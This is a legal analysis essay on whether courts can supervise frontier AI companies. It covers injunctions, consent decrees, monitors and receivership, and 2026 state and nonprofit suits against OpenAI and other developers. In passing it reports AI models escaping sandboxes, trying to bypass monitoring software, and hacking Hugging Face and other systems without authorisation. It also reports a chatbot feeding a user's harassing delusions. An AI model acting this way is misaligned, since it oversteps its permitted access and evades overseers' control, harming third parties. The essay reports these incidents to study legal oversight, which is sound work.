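# Can courts govern frontier AI companies? Injunctions, removal of leaders, consent decrees and receivership

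## What does it mean for a court to govern a company?

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a circuit court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). If the judge agrees, someone will have to decide which guardrails are good enough and then check whether OpenAI is using them.

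A court governs a company, in the sense used here, when a judge or somebody the judge appoints makes or checks decisions that the company's managers would otherwise make alone. In the United States, directors and the managers they hire ordinarily run companies, within rules that legislatures write and agencies enforce, and a judge becomes involved only when somebody sues. Most lawsuits are about something that has already happened, but some end in an order about how the company must behave for years afterwards, and the judge then has to see that the company obeys it. American judges have supervised telephone and software companies in this way, and also prisons, utilities and water systems.

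The new targets are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Florida has asked for a court order against one of them, and in November 2026 four nonprofits sued five of them to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The federal government has declined to enact guardrails of its own (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*), which is probably much of the reason plaintiffs have turned to judges.

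### How a lawsuit produces an order

A lawsuit begins when a plaintiff (a person, a company or a government body) files a complaint. The complaint must name a legal wrong, and being dangerous is not in itself one. Florida, for instance, relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on the old doctrine of public nuisance. In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to an overview by the U.S. Courts. The defendant can also ask the judge to dismiss the case early, for example because the plaintiff lacks standing, which requires showing a harm of its own that is connected to the dispute. State courts such as Florida's have their own rules, but the process is much the same.

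If the case survives, the two sides go through discovery, in which they hand over documents and witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath. The great majority of civil cases end before trial, by settlement or by a judge's ruling. In the rest, the liability phase determines whether the defendant committed the wrong. The plaintiff need only show that its claims are more likely true than not, a lower standard than in criminal law. If the defendant is found liable, the court decides on a remedy, meaning what it will order because of the wrong. In a large case the remedies phase can be almost a second trial, with its own witnesses and long opinion. The loser may appeal, and the appeals court reviews the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again.

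The two remedies that matter here are damages and injunctions. Damages are money for harm already done. A large award may well frighten a company into changing its ways, but the company chooses how, and the court's involvement ends once the company has paid. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and the court stays involved after issuing it. The judge can enforce it through contempt, a finding that somebody disobeyed the order, which can bring fines, jail or stronger orders. (A court can also declare the parties' rights without ordering anything.) Plaintiffs often want both damages and an injunction. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, asked in June for damages and an end to the practices it complained of.

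Courts can also issue injunctions before deciding a case. In an emergency, a federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, for up to 14 days at first. A preliminary injunction requires notice and usually lasts until the judge decides the case. Florida's courts call this a temporary injunction, and the state has requested one against OpenAI. A court issues a permanent injunction only if the plaintiff wins at trial.

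### The tools, from least to most intrusive

The ranking below goes by how much decision-making moves out of the managers' hands.

1. Injunction. The judge orders the company to do a specific thing or to stop doing it, and can punish disobedience as contempt. A permanent injunction runs until its term expires or the judge lifts it.
2. Consent decree. The two sides negotiate a settlement and the judge enters it as a court order, so that a company that breaks its word also risks contempt. It ends on the date the parties agreed, or when the judge finds that the company has met its terms.
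3. Monitor. An outsider, whom the parties often name in the decree, checks compliance and reports to the judge but has no power to run the company. The post normally ends with the decree.
4. Special master or technical committee. The judge appoints a special master to find facts or to oversee part of a case; a technical committee is a panel of experts, set up under a decree, who inspect the company's technology and advise on compliance. The master leaves when the task is complete, and the committee usually stays for the life of the decree.
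5. Removal of leaders. Where a statute or corporate law allows it, the judge puts an executive or director out of office or bars that person from holding one. The board or the shareholders choose a successor, and the court's part is then usually over.
6. Break-up. The judge orders the company to sell or separate part of its business, often with a trustee to push the sale through. The court can withdraw once the separated business stands on its own.
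7. Receivership. A receiver, whom the judge appoints, takes control of the organisation or its property in place of its managers and answers to the judge. Control goes back to the managers, or on to a buyer, only when the judge orders it.

Some related terms are easy to confuse with these. A consent order is a settlement with an agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and it binds the company under that agency's law. A custodian, in Delaware corporate law, is a court appointee who takes over some or all of a board's powers. A structural remedy is any order that changes an organisation's ownership, leadership or form, as opposed to one that only regulates its conduct.

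The ranking is a poor guide to how much each tool harms a company. An injunction that halted training for three months could hurt an AI developer far more than ten years with an on-site monitor. Judges also combine the tools. In one judgment in the federal government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta prohibited certain contracts, made Google share some data with competitors and set up a technical committee, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, treats that judgment as the end of a long shift in which supervision of conduct went from a fallback when a break-up was unavailable to the usual way to correct a market.

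The tools also rest on different kinds of authority. A consent decree has traditionally counted as a hybrid of long-term contract and court order, as Goldfarb explained in the *NYU Law Review*. Much of the judge's power over the company therefore comes from what the company agreed to. Monitors are most familiar from police reform, where a monitoring team reports regularly to the court and the community, as the City of Minneapolis describes in *Consent decree explained*. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs special masters. It allows a court to appoint one where the parties consent, where some exceptional condition justifies outside fact-finding, or for work before and after trial that no available judge could do effectively and in time. Checking on an AI developer after judgment would fit most naturally under the last of these. The federal rules offer much less guidance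 on receivers, since Rule 66 mostly refers judges to the historical practice of the federal courts.

Even a break-up, which seems to settle the matter at once, requires someone to decide which parts of the company to separate. In a separate case, about Google's advertising technology, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) published a proposed judgment that would have required Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX. A trustee would have settled any dispute over which assets the buyer reasonably needed, subject to the plaintiffs' written approval.

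### What there would be to oversee

An overseer of an AI developer would have roughly five tasks to watch. One is the training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The overseer would need to know what the company is training, on what scale, and under what conditions it will stop. Walker and Lotz reported that OpenAI recently said it was pausing training on its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. (Alignment is the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.) A judge can easily order such a pause but would find it harder to decide when the improvements are sufficient to end it.

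Safety tests before release look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model a single week of evaluation and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business's *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A court could set a minimum number of weeks, but that would not ensure that the tests measure the right things.

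Overseeing the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is a separate task. It means checking who has access to them and how the company would notice a theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, and no later order will reliably get every copy back. The company's internal use of models is easier to overlook. Developers use new models for their own coding and research, sometimes well before any public release, so an order that covers only products on sale would miss this use.

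The last task is responding to incidents. Walker and Lotz reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of them, including cases of models escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and trying to bypass the software that monitors them. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm in the real world, so an overseer would have to pick out the few serious cases quickly.

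### Five tests of competence

Whether a court could do this work depends on five things, and a court can pass on some and fail on others.

To govern a company, a court needs to know what is happening inside it. Discovery is a powerful tool, but it mostly yields documents and testimony about the past, and supervision requires current information. The best precedent is probably the technical committee that monitored Microsoft after its antitrust case. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2026) attributes that committee's success largely to its access, which included a presence in Microsoft's offices and the ability to interview employees, read source code and test products. At an AI developer, equivalent access would presumably include training records and unreleased models.

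A court needs enough *expertise* to understand what it finds. Judges are generalists, and scholars disagree about how much that matters. Judges have long turned to special masters for help with scientific and technological questions, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. Google's committee has expertise in software engineering, information retrieval, AI, behavioural science and data ethics, according to PYMNTS.

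*Speed* is whether the court can act before the company makes the decision the court wants to influence. The Google search case shows the problem even in a business that moves more slowly than frontier AI. In 2024 the court found that Google had a monopoly, and in September 2025 it ruled on remedies. By then, Judge Mehta wrote, "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat*, 2025).

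*Enforcement* is whether the court can make the company obey. Contempt is a powerful sanction, but it requires a clear order. Federal injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what they forbid or require, and in December 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found an injunction defective because it lacked that detail. The court warned against contempt findings based on "a decree too vague to be understood". One clause in the Google search judgment, in the U.S. Department of Justice's copy, forbids Google to make a phone maker's app store licence conditional on refusing rival AI products. A lawyer can tell whether Google has broken that clause, but an order for "independent safety guardrails" would need much more detailed drafting before anyone could tell whether a company had complied.

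Federal judges have an option short of contempt when a party fails to perform a specific act that a judgment requires. Under Rule 70, the court can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. This works well for signing a deed, but a substitute carrying out a safety evaluation would need the developer's model weights, its computers and probably some of its staff.

The *exit* question is whether the court can hand control back. Under the federal rule that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*, a judge may release a party from a judgment if the party has satisfied it or if it would no longer be fair to keep applying it. The Supreme Court's older test was stricter and did not allow changes while the purposes of the decree "have not been fully achieved". Full achievement is hard to define for an AI developer. A prison can get its population below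 a set number, but safety has no such number, and each new model raises the question again.

### Why winning a case is not enough

A judge or jury decides once whether a company is liable for what it has already done, using a closed record and with lawyers on both sides whose job is to bring out everything relevant. A court supervising a company is concerned with what the company does next, and the company knows far more about that than the court or the opposing party does.

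Appeals courts also review the finding of a violation separately from the remedy. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had violated antitrust law but, in the same decision, reversed the order to break up the company, as the California Lawyers Association recounts. This left the government without a remedy until a court approved a negotiated judgment in 2002.

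Google's case has gone further in the same direction. Mehta wrote of a "healthy dose of humility" in choosing remedies, MLex reported, and offered to revisit a ban on some of Google's payments if competition did not recover. He then told the parties to turn his 223-page ruling into a joint draft judgment. In a later opinion, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote that this was "when the devil reared its head". By February 2026 the two sides were arguing about the technical committee's workload and pay. The government wanted full-time members on salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, and Google, which has to cover the cost, disagreed, PYMNTS reported. Members also had to sign agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, among others, before work could begin. In May, eight months after the remedies ruling, the search for candidates for the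 fourth and fifth of the five seats was still under way, according to a status report published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Both sides have appealed, so the committee is monitoring compliance with a judgment that a higher court may still change.

Judges had already spent years studying Google's business, and the plaintiffs had completed a full trial. Florida wants its order against OpenAI before trial. If it succeeds, the judge in Highlands County would start supervising an AI developer with no finding of liability and only the evidence the parties can put together for a hearing.

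## What have courts been asked to do about the safety of frontier AI?

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. In her emergency application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), she asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving him access to his account or any of its other products, and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. Judge Harold Kahn held a hearing on April 13 and ordered OpenAI the same day to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

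OpenAI had already suspended the account, so keeping it locked was little burden. Anyone with access to the account records could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed the order, and Kahn did not need to know how a language model works. Plaintiffs have since asked for far larger orders. Nine states are suing OpenAI, and four nonprofits want a judge to halt work at five companies.

### Florida's complaint

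Florida sued first, filing against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on June 1 in the circuit court for Highlands County. The filing is 83 pages long (Waagmeester, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*). Its ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

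These theories lead to different kinds of order. Negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) and strict liability (a seller's responsibility for a defective product, however careful the seller was) mostly produce damages. A deceptive practices claim can produce an order to stop making false statements. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. Its traditional remedy is abatement, in which the judge orders the defendant to get rid of the problem. Abatement has no fixed content, so public nuisance probably gives a judge the most room to intervene in how the company is run.

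The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI is mostly about the gap between how the company advertises ChatGPT and how ChatGPT behaves. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, with no warning that it can be wrong. The state contrasts these with an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on around 45% of questions about world events. The most serious allegations are about deaths, including the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT at length and those in the mass shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT.

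Florida also wants Altman held liable for harm to Floridians, arguing that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Holding him liable for those past decisions would leave him in his job. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which was before a jury in May, is the one that targets the company's structure. Naming Altman as a defendant could still matter for enforcement, because a judge can direct an order at him by name and hold him in contempt if he disobeys it.

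Florida tried to keep the case in its own courts. It disclaimed all federal claims and wrote that it cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and standards. The case was still moved to federal court, which defendants can do if the plaintiff could have filed there originally, for instance because the case depends on federal law. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida asked for its injunction about two weeks later.

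### The September motion

The motion of September 28 goes well beyond advertising. Going by Stan's account, Florida wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- develop no new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
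- curb the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person;
- stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Five of these demands concern a consumer product and its users. They fit the complaint, in which Florida bases the court's authority over OpenAI on its millions of users in the state and asks for an end to the practices "in the State of Florida". The demand about new models is different, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and a company cannot train a model more carefully for Florida than for everyone else. If the judge grants that demand, a county circuit court will in effect have set a condition on OpenAI's research worldwide.

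To support that demand, Florida cites the conduct of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Its motion describes the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The motion also cites an attack on RubyGems, which distributes packages of code to programmers, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Finally, it cites the press report on tens of thousands of incidents, published two days before the filing.

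These incidents are better evidence about safety than most of the June complaint because they concern what the models did rather than how a user read an advertisement. But they don't fit the legal claims well. None of the named targets is a Florida consumer, and if OpenAI told Floridians that its technology was safe while its agents were breaking into other people's systems, the natural remedy is to order it to stop saying so. To win a limit on training, Florida probably has to rely on public nuisance and persuade the judge that developing the models is itself part of the nuisance.

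Florida makes the unusual argument that the defendants have already publicly endorsed its request. The state wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors do before they passed the Sirens. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, invited Altman to join the motion if he had meant what he said about slowing down. If Altman had accepted, the two sides could have written the limits together and asked the judge to enter them as a consent decree.

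An OpenAI spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that the company wants to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a fair reply to the mast argument. A company can consistently support a rule that binds all its competitors and oppose an order that binds it alone, since the order would make it fall behind developers who carry on as before. The endorsement probably helps Florida more on whether stopping is workable, because OpenAI will find it hard to tell a judge that it isn't when it recently chose to stop.

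There seems to have been no ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI announced both of its training pauses before September 28, so neither was a response to the motion.

The first followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of August 18, gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach and early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Florida's suit had been on file for eleven weeks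 by then, and OpenAI did not mention it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

The second pause, the open-ended one on OpenAI's most capable models, was wider. It began on September 20, after a model got out of its sandbox and reached the internet, according to one of two AI-written summaries of a Verge article in SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). An AI-written summary is weak evidence for the exact date or the reason, but this one appeared in a digest dated September 27, the day before Florida filed its motion, so the motion cannot have caused the pause. OpenAI's lawyers may have had the June lawsuit in mind, though nothing in the company's published reasons suggests this.

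OpenAI's August statement is useful for another purpose, because it shows how specific a safety rule can be. The company described the following requirements, among others:

- Code written by a model, or otherwise untrusted, must run in an environment with stronger isolation than before.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.
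- If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A judge could copy rules like these into an order almost word for word, and an inspector could check the 30-minute rule in particular against logs. Florida's phrase "independent safety guardrails" contains no comparable rule.

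Borrowing from the company in this way has two problems. OpenAI wrote the rules, decides which models they apply to and holds the logs, so the rules would not be independent of the company even if a court made them binding. They would also become outdated quickly. OpenAI was already revising its framework in August, and a decree that locked in the August version could require the company to keep running monitors that its engineers had replaced with better ones.

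The leading developers disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A judge deciding whether a company should stop training would hear from well-qualified witnesses on both sides.

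### Eight more states

On October 14 eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the courts:

| State | Court |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court |
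| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court |

The states coordinated, using the same outside lawyers and filing complaints with long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed, without basis, that harmful products were safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) summarises this as concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety. The alleged harms include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Another charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, which in Montana supports a claim under state privacy law.

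Some of the allegations concern the company's research. The states accuse OpenAI of doing too little safety testing between releases and of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Of all the claims in the eight suits, that count could most directly lead a judge to regulate work inside the laboratory.

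The other claims rely largely on deception law, which is an indirect way to make a model safer. For example, a court could find that OpenAI's computing pledge misled the public by promising more safety research than the company delivered, and order the company not to mislead the public again. OpenAI could comply by doing the research or, much more cheaply, by making no more promises. If it stopped making promises, the public would be less misled, which is the purpose of these statutes, but the models would be no safer and outsiders might know less about them than before.

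Nine state courts, counting Florida's, now have many of the same claims before them. Federal courts can assign related cases from around the country to one judge for pretrial work, but no such procedure joins cases in the courts of different states. California has coordinated many of the private suits against OpenAI within its own court system, and the lawyers who filed four more in San Francisco on October 14 expect those to join. The attorneys general's cases have no common judge, so one court might order strict age checks while another rejects them. OpenAI would then have to build a product that satisfied all nine orders or sell a different one in each state. It could vary age checks by state, as companies often do with privacy rules, but for training it would have to follow the strictest order everywhere.

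Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's August settlement over teenagers' use of social media may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI, and many of the new claims resemble the ones it resolved. If OpenAI settles in the same way, its obligations will come from negotiation, and a judge may have little to do beyond approving the text and hearing complaints of a breach. The suits were less than two months old in early December.

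### Five companies at once

The November suit aims to stop the development of advanced AI systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks", according to the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed it in San Francisco on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. Public Citizen is a long-established consumer advocacy group, and Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online.

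The nonprofits named five developers in their suit, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, because an order against all five would leave none of them free to overtake the others. But the order would not apply to developers abroad, or to an American company that caught up after the suit began.

How much the order would stop depends on what the words about bioweapons and cyberattacks mean. If they describe all advanced AI systems, the nonprofits want a general halt, but if they cover only the systems that have such dangerous abilities, work on the others could continue. The narrower reading sounds easier for a judge to accept, but somebody would have to decide which systems it covers, and that has proved difficult even for the people who build them. In August OpenAI could say only that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may" meet its threshold for critical hacking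 ability. A company also learns much of what a model can do by training it, so a ban based on a model's abilities might not take effect until the model exists.

The nonprofits' right to sue is less secure than the states'. An attorney general can sue in the public interest under the state's consumer protection law, and Florida's complaint relies on that power. Private groups generally need standing, which requires them to show a harm of their own, and that is difficult when everybody shares the risk. The suit was about three weeks old in early December, too early for a ruling on these questions.

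Developers that slow down can also face the opposite accusation, that they illegally agreed with competitors to hold back AI development. Such claims usually rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiff has to prove an agreement, not just that several companies slowed down at about the same time. The public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in August would help the defence, at least for that period. A plaintiff who won could ask for an injunction against further coordination, which is roughly the reverse of what the nonprofits want. A cautious company therefore has one reason to prefer a court order to a private understanding, because it would be safer if it stopped training on a judge's order than if it stopped after talking to its rivals.

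### How precise are the requests?

The table lists what an overseer would have to examine under each request and which of a judge's tools this oversight would probably require. The last column is an inference from the nature of each request, because the plaintiffs have mostly asked for injunctions without saying who would supervise compliance.

| Request | What someone would have to check | Tools it would probably need |
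|---|---|---|
| Doe: keep one user off ChatGPT | Account records | Temporary restraining order (granted) |
| Florida: no minors, and no data from under-13s without consent | Age checks and data collection | Injunction, perhaps with a monitor |
| Florida: no false claims about safety | Advertisements and public statements | Injunction |
| Florida: less human-like manner, no prolonging of conversations | Large samples of ChatGPT's conversations | Injunction and a technical expert |
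| Florida: no new models without independent guardrails | Training runs and unreleased models | Injunction and a technical committee or special master |
| Eight states: claims about deception and children's data, plus Iowa's count on testing agents | Mostly marketing and data; in Iowa, test environments too | Injunction or consent decree, with a monitor |
| Nonprofits: stop development of dangerous advanced systems | Training and capabilities at five companies | Injunction and a technical committee with access to all five |

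Even the consumer requests vary in how easy it is to check compliance. A program can search ChatGPT's output for the word "I" in seconds. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot prolonged a conversation to keep somebody engaged, because a helpful follow-up question and a manipulative one can look the same.

The requests that matter most for the dangers of frontier AI are also the vaguest. Almost every word of Florida's demand about new models needs a definition. "New" might include an update to a model already on sale. "Developing" could mean only the largest training runs or also every small experiment, and OpenAI treated the two differently in its own pause in August. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the guardrails as "third-party", which leaves open whether the third party would design them, test them or have a veto over the next training run,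 which would give it control over one of the company's most important decisions.

A sympathetic judge could ask Florida to draft a narrower order. A workable version might specify the computing power or ability above which it applies, an outside organisation to run the tests, the results that would allow training to continue, and someone to settle disputes within days. Developers themselves disagree on each of these technical choices, and the judge would have to make them, or appoint someone who could, before the order was clear enough to enforce.

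## When may a judge order an AI developer to stop or change course?

A plaintiff must qualify for an injunction before a judge can set its terms, such as compute thresholds and evaluators. The tests differ between federal and state courts, and an attorney general can meet most of them more easily than a nonprofit can.

### The tests

The leading federal case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), concerned safety restrictions on naval training. Environmental groups had persuaded the lower courts to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in exercises off southern California, because sonar can injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged.

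*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling against OpenAI in a trademark dispute by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the four things a plaintiff must show under the Supreme Court's *Winter* test. The plaintiff must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The balance of equities (roughly, the hardship to each side) must favour the plaintiff, and the injunction must be in the public interest. The word "likely" matters for AI because the lower courts in *Winter* had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court rejected as too lenient.

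The federal test for a permanent injunction comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A plaintiff who has won the case must still show an irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. The Supreme Court required this of a patent holder that had won at trial, rejecting the appeals court's view that an injunction should follow almost automatically. A plaintiff could therefore prove that an AI developer broke the law and receive only damages.

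Florida's motion and the eight other states' suits are in state courts, which apply their own tests. The table compares what a plaintiff must show to get an order before trial in federal, California and Florida courts.

| Court and plaintiff | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Federal court | The four *Winter* factors |
| Federal court in California and other western states, alternative test | Serious questions about the merits and hardships that tip sharply its way, plus the other two *Winter* factors |
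| California state court, private plaintiff | A likelihood of winning, which the judge weighs against the harm to each side while the case runs |
| California state court, public plaintiff suing under a law that provides for injunctions | A reasonable probability of winning; the judge then presumes that the harm to the public is greater |
| Florida state court, private plaintiff | A substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy in money, and the public interest |
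| Florida state court, state enforcing a law that provides for injunctions | A substantial likelihood of winning and the public interest; judges usually presume the harm |

The presumption for public plaintiffs in California comes from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a case about a hazardous waste site. A defendant can defeat the presumption by showing that the order would cause the defendant grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harm to both sides. An AI developer facing a halt to training could probably show such harm.

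Even so, a public plaintiff in California can win a far-reaching order before trial. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, which would have required both companies to rebuild their businesses. The companies warned that they might suspend service in the state. An appeals court put the order on hold, then upheld it in October. Within two weeks, California's voters exempted the companies from the law it enforced. The nonprofits suing the five developers cannot use the presumption, but California's attorney general could.

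### What the statutes let a judge do

Once a plaintiff qualifies, both states' consumer laws give judges broad powers. Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code lets judges make "such orders or judgments, including the appointment of a receiver, as may be necessary" to prevent unfair competition, which the code defines to include any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

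Florida's section 501.207, which the Florida Attorney General cites as a basis for the court's jurisdiction, gives judges a similar power in more detail. A judge may appoint a receiver, order a defendant to sell its interest in a business, place reasonable restrictions on its future activities, and order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise". The statute would therefore allow a Florida circuit judge to do far more to OpenAI than the attorney general has requested. But courts usually use these powers against outright frauds with little legitimate business to protect, and a judge would need strong reasons to use them on a company like OpenAI.

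The trademark case suggests that OpenAI's own pauses would not be enough by themselves to avoid an order. iyO, a small hardware company, sued in June 2025 over OpenAI's plan to sell devices under the name "io", and won a temporary restraining order 11 days later. In February 2026 OpenAI decided to drop the name and argued that there was nothing left to forbid. Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument, because a defendant that stops voluntarily has to make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur, and a declaration from an OpenAI vice president did not do that. iyO had also found eight applications for similar trademarks, and OpenAI had not said whether it was connected to the applicant.

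Thompson also quoted an older decision, under which an injunction places little burden on a defendant who sincerely intends to obey the law anyway. Florida could use the same reasoning about the pause, but it is weaker there. OpenAI told the court that it no longer planned to use the name, so by its own account an order against using it would burden it little. It does plan to resume training, and an injunction would prevent it from deciding for itself when to do so.

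### Who may sue, and over what harm

Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and most people who fear advanced AI have not.

A nonprofit's best reply is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to sue because it had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, separately from preparing the lawsuit. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative could presumably point to similar spending. They would be worse off in federal court, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something. Defendants may still hesitate to move such a case to federal court, because a judge there who finds no standing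 normally sends it back to state court instead of ending it.

Another difficulty is that a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. Thompson required none from iyO because OpenAI had not asked for one. Five companies facing a freeze would certainly ask, and their losses could run to billions of dollars. Judges often set small bonds for public interest groups, but it is hard to guess what they would do when the possible losses are this large. Florida's rules let a judge waive the bond for the state.

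The harm itself is the deepest problem, because it may be both catastrophic and unlikely. Judge Richard Posner once turned the decision into a formula, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

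Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 40% chance of winning its case against an AI developer, and that a three-month halt would cost the developer $6 billion. The expected harm to the public from waiting must then be more than $9 billion to justify the halt. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster in those three months has an expected cost of $10 billion, which is just enough. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $1 billion and the state falls far short. Experts disagree about such probabilities by much more than a factor of ten, and the formula doesn't help a judge estimate them.

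*Winter* makes it harder still for plaintiffs, because it requires irreparable harm to be likely, and a one-in-a-thousand chance doesn't meet that standard. Federal courts have also been unreceptive to claims about remote catastrophes. When two men sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing that it would destroy the Earth, the courts dismissed the case without a trial on the physics.

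A pollution case, *Reserve Mining v. EPA*, is more helpful to plaintiffs. An iron ore plant was dumping 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, and the waste contained fibres resembling asbestos. Nobody could show that the fibres in the water had made anyone ill. In April 1974 the trial judge closed the plant, and an appeals court let it reopen within days. The following year the appeals court held that the uncertain risk justified an order, but gave the company reasonable time to stop dumping. Someone suing an AI developer could ask for a similar order, perhaps one that sets a deadline for better containment while training continues.

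Florida can also avoid much of the speculation by pointing to harm that has already happened. OpenAI's models broke into other people's computer systems, and an order to prevent more break-ins does not depend on estimates of how likely AI is to end the world.

### Does the legal wrong extend to training?

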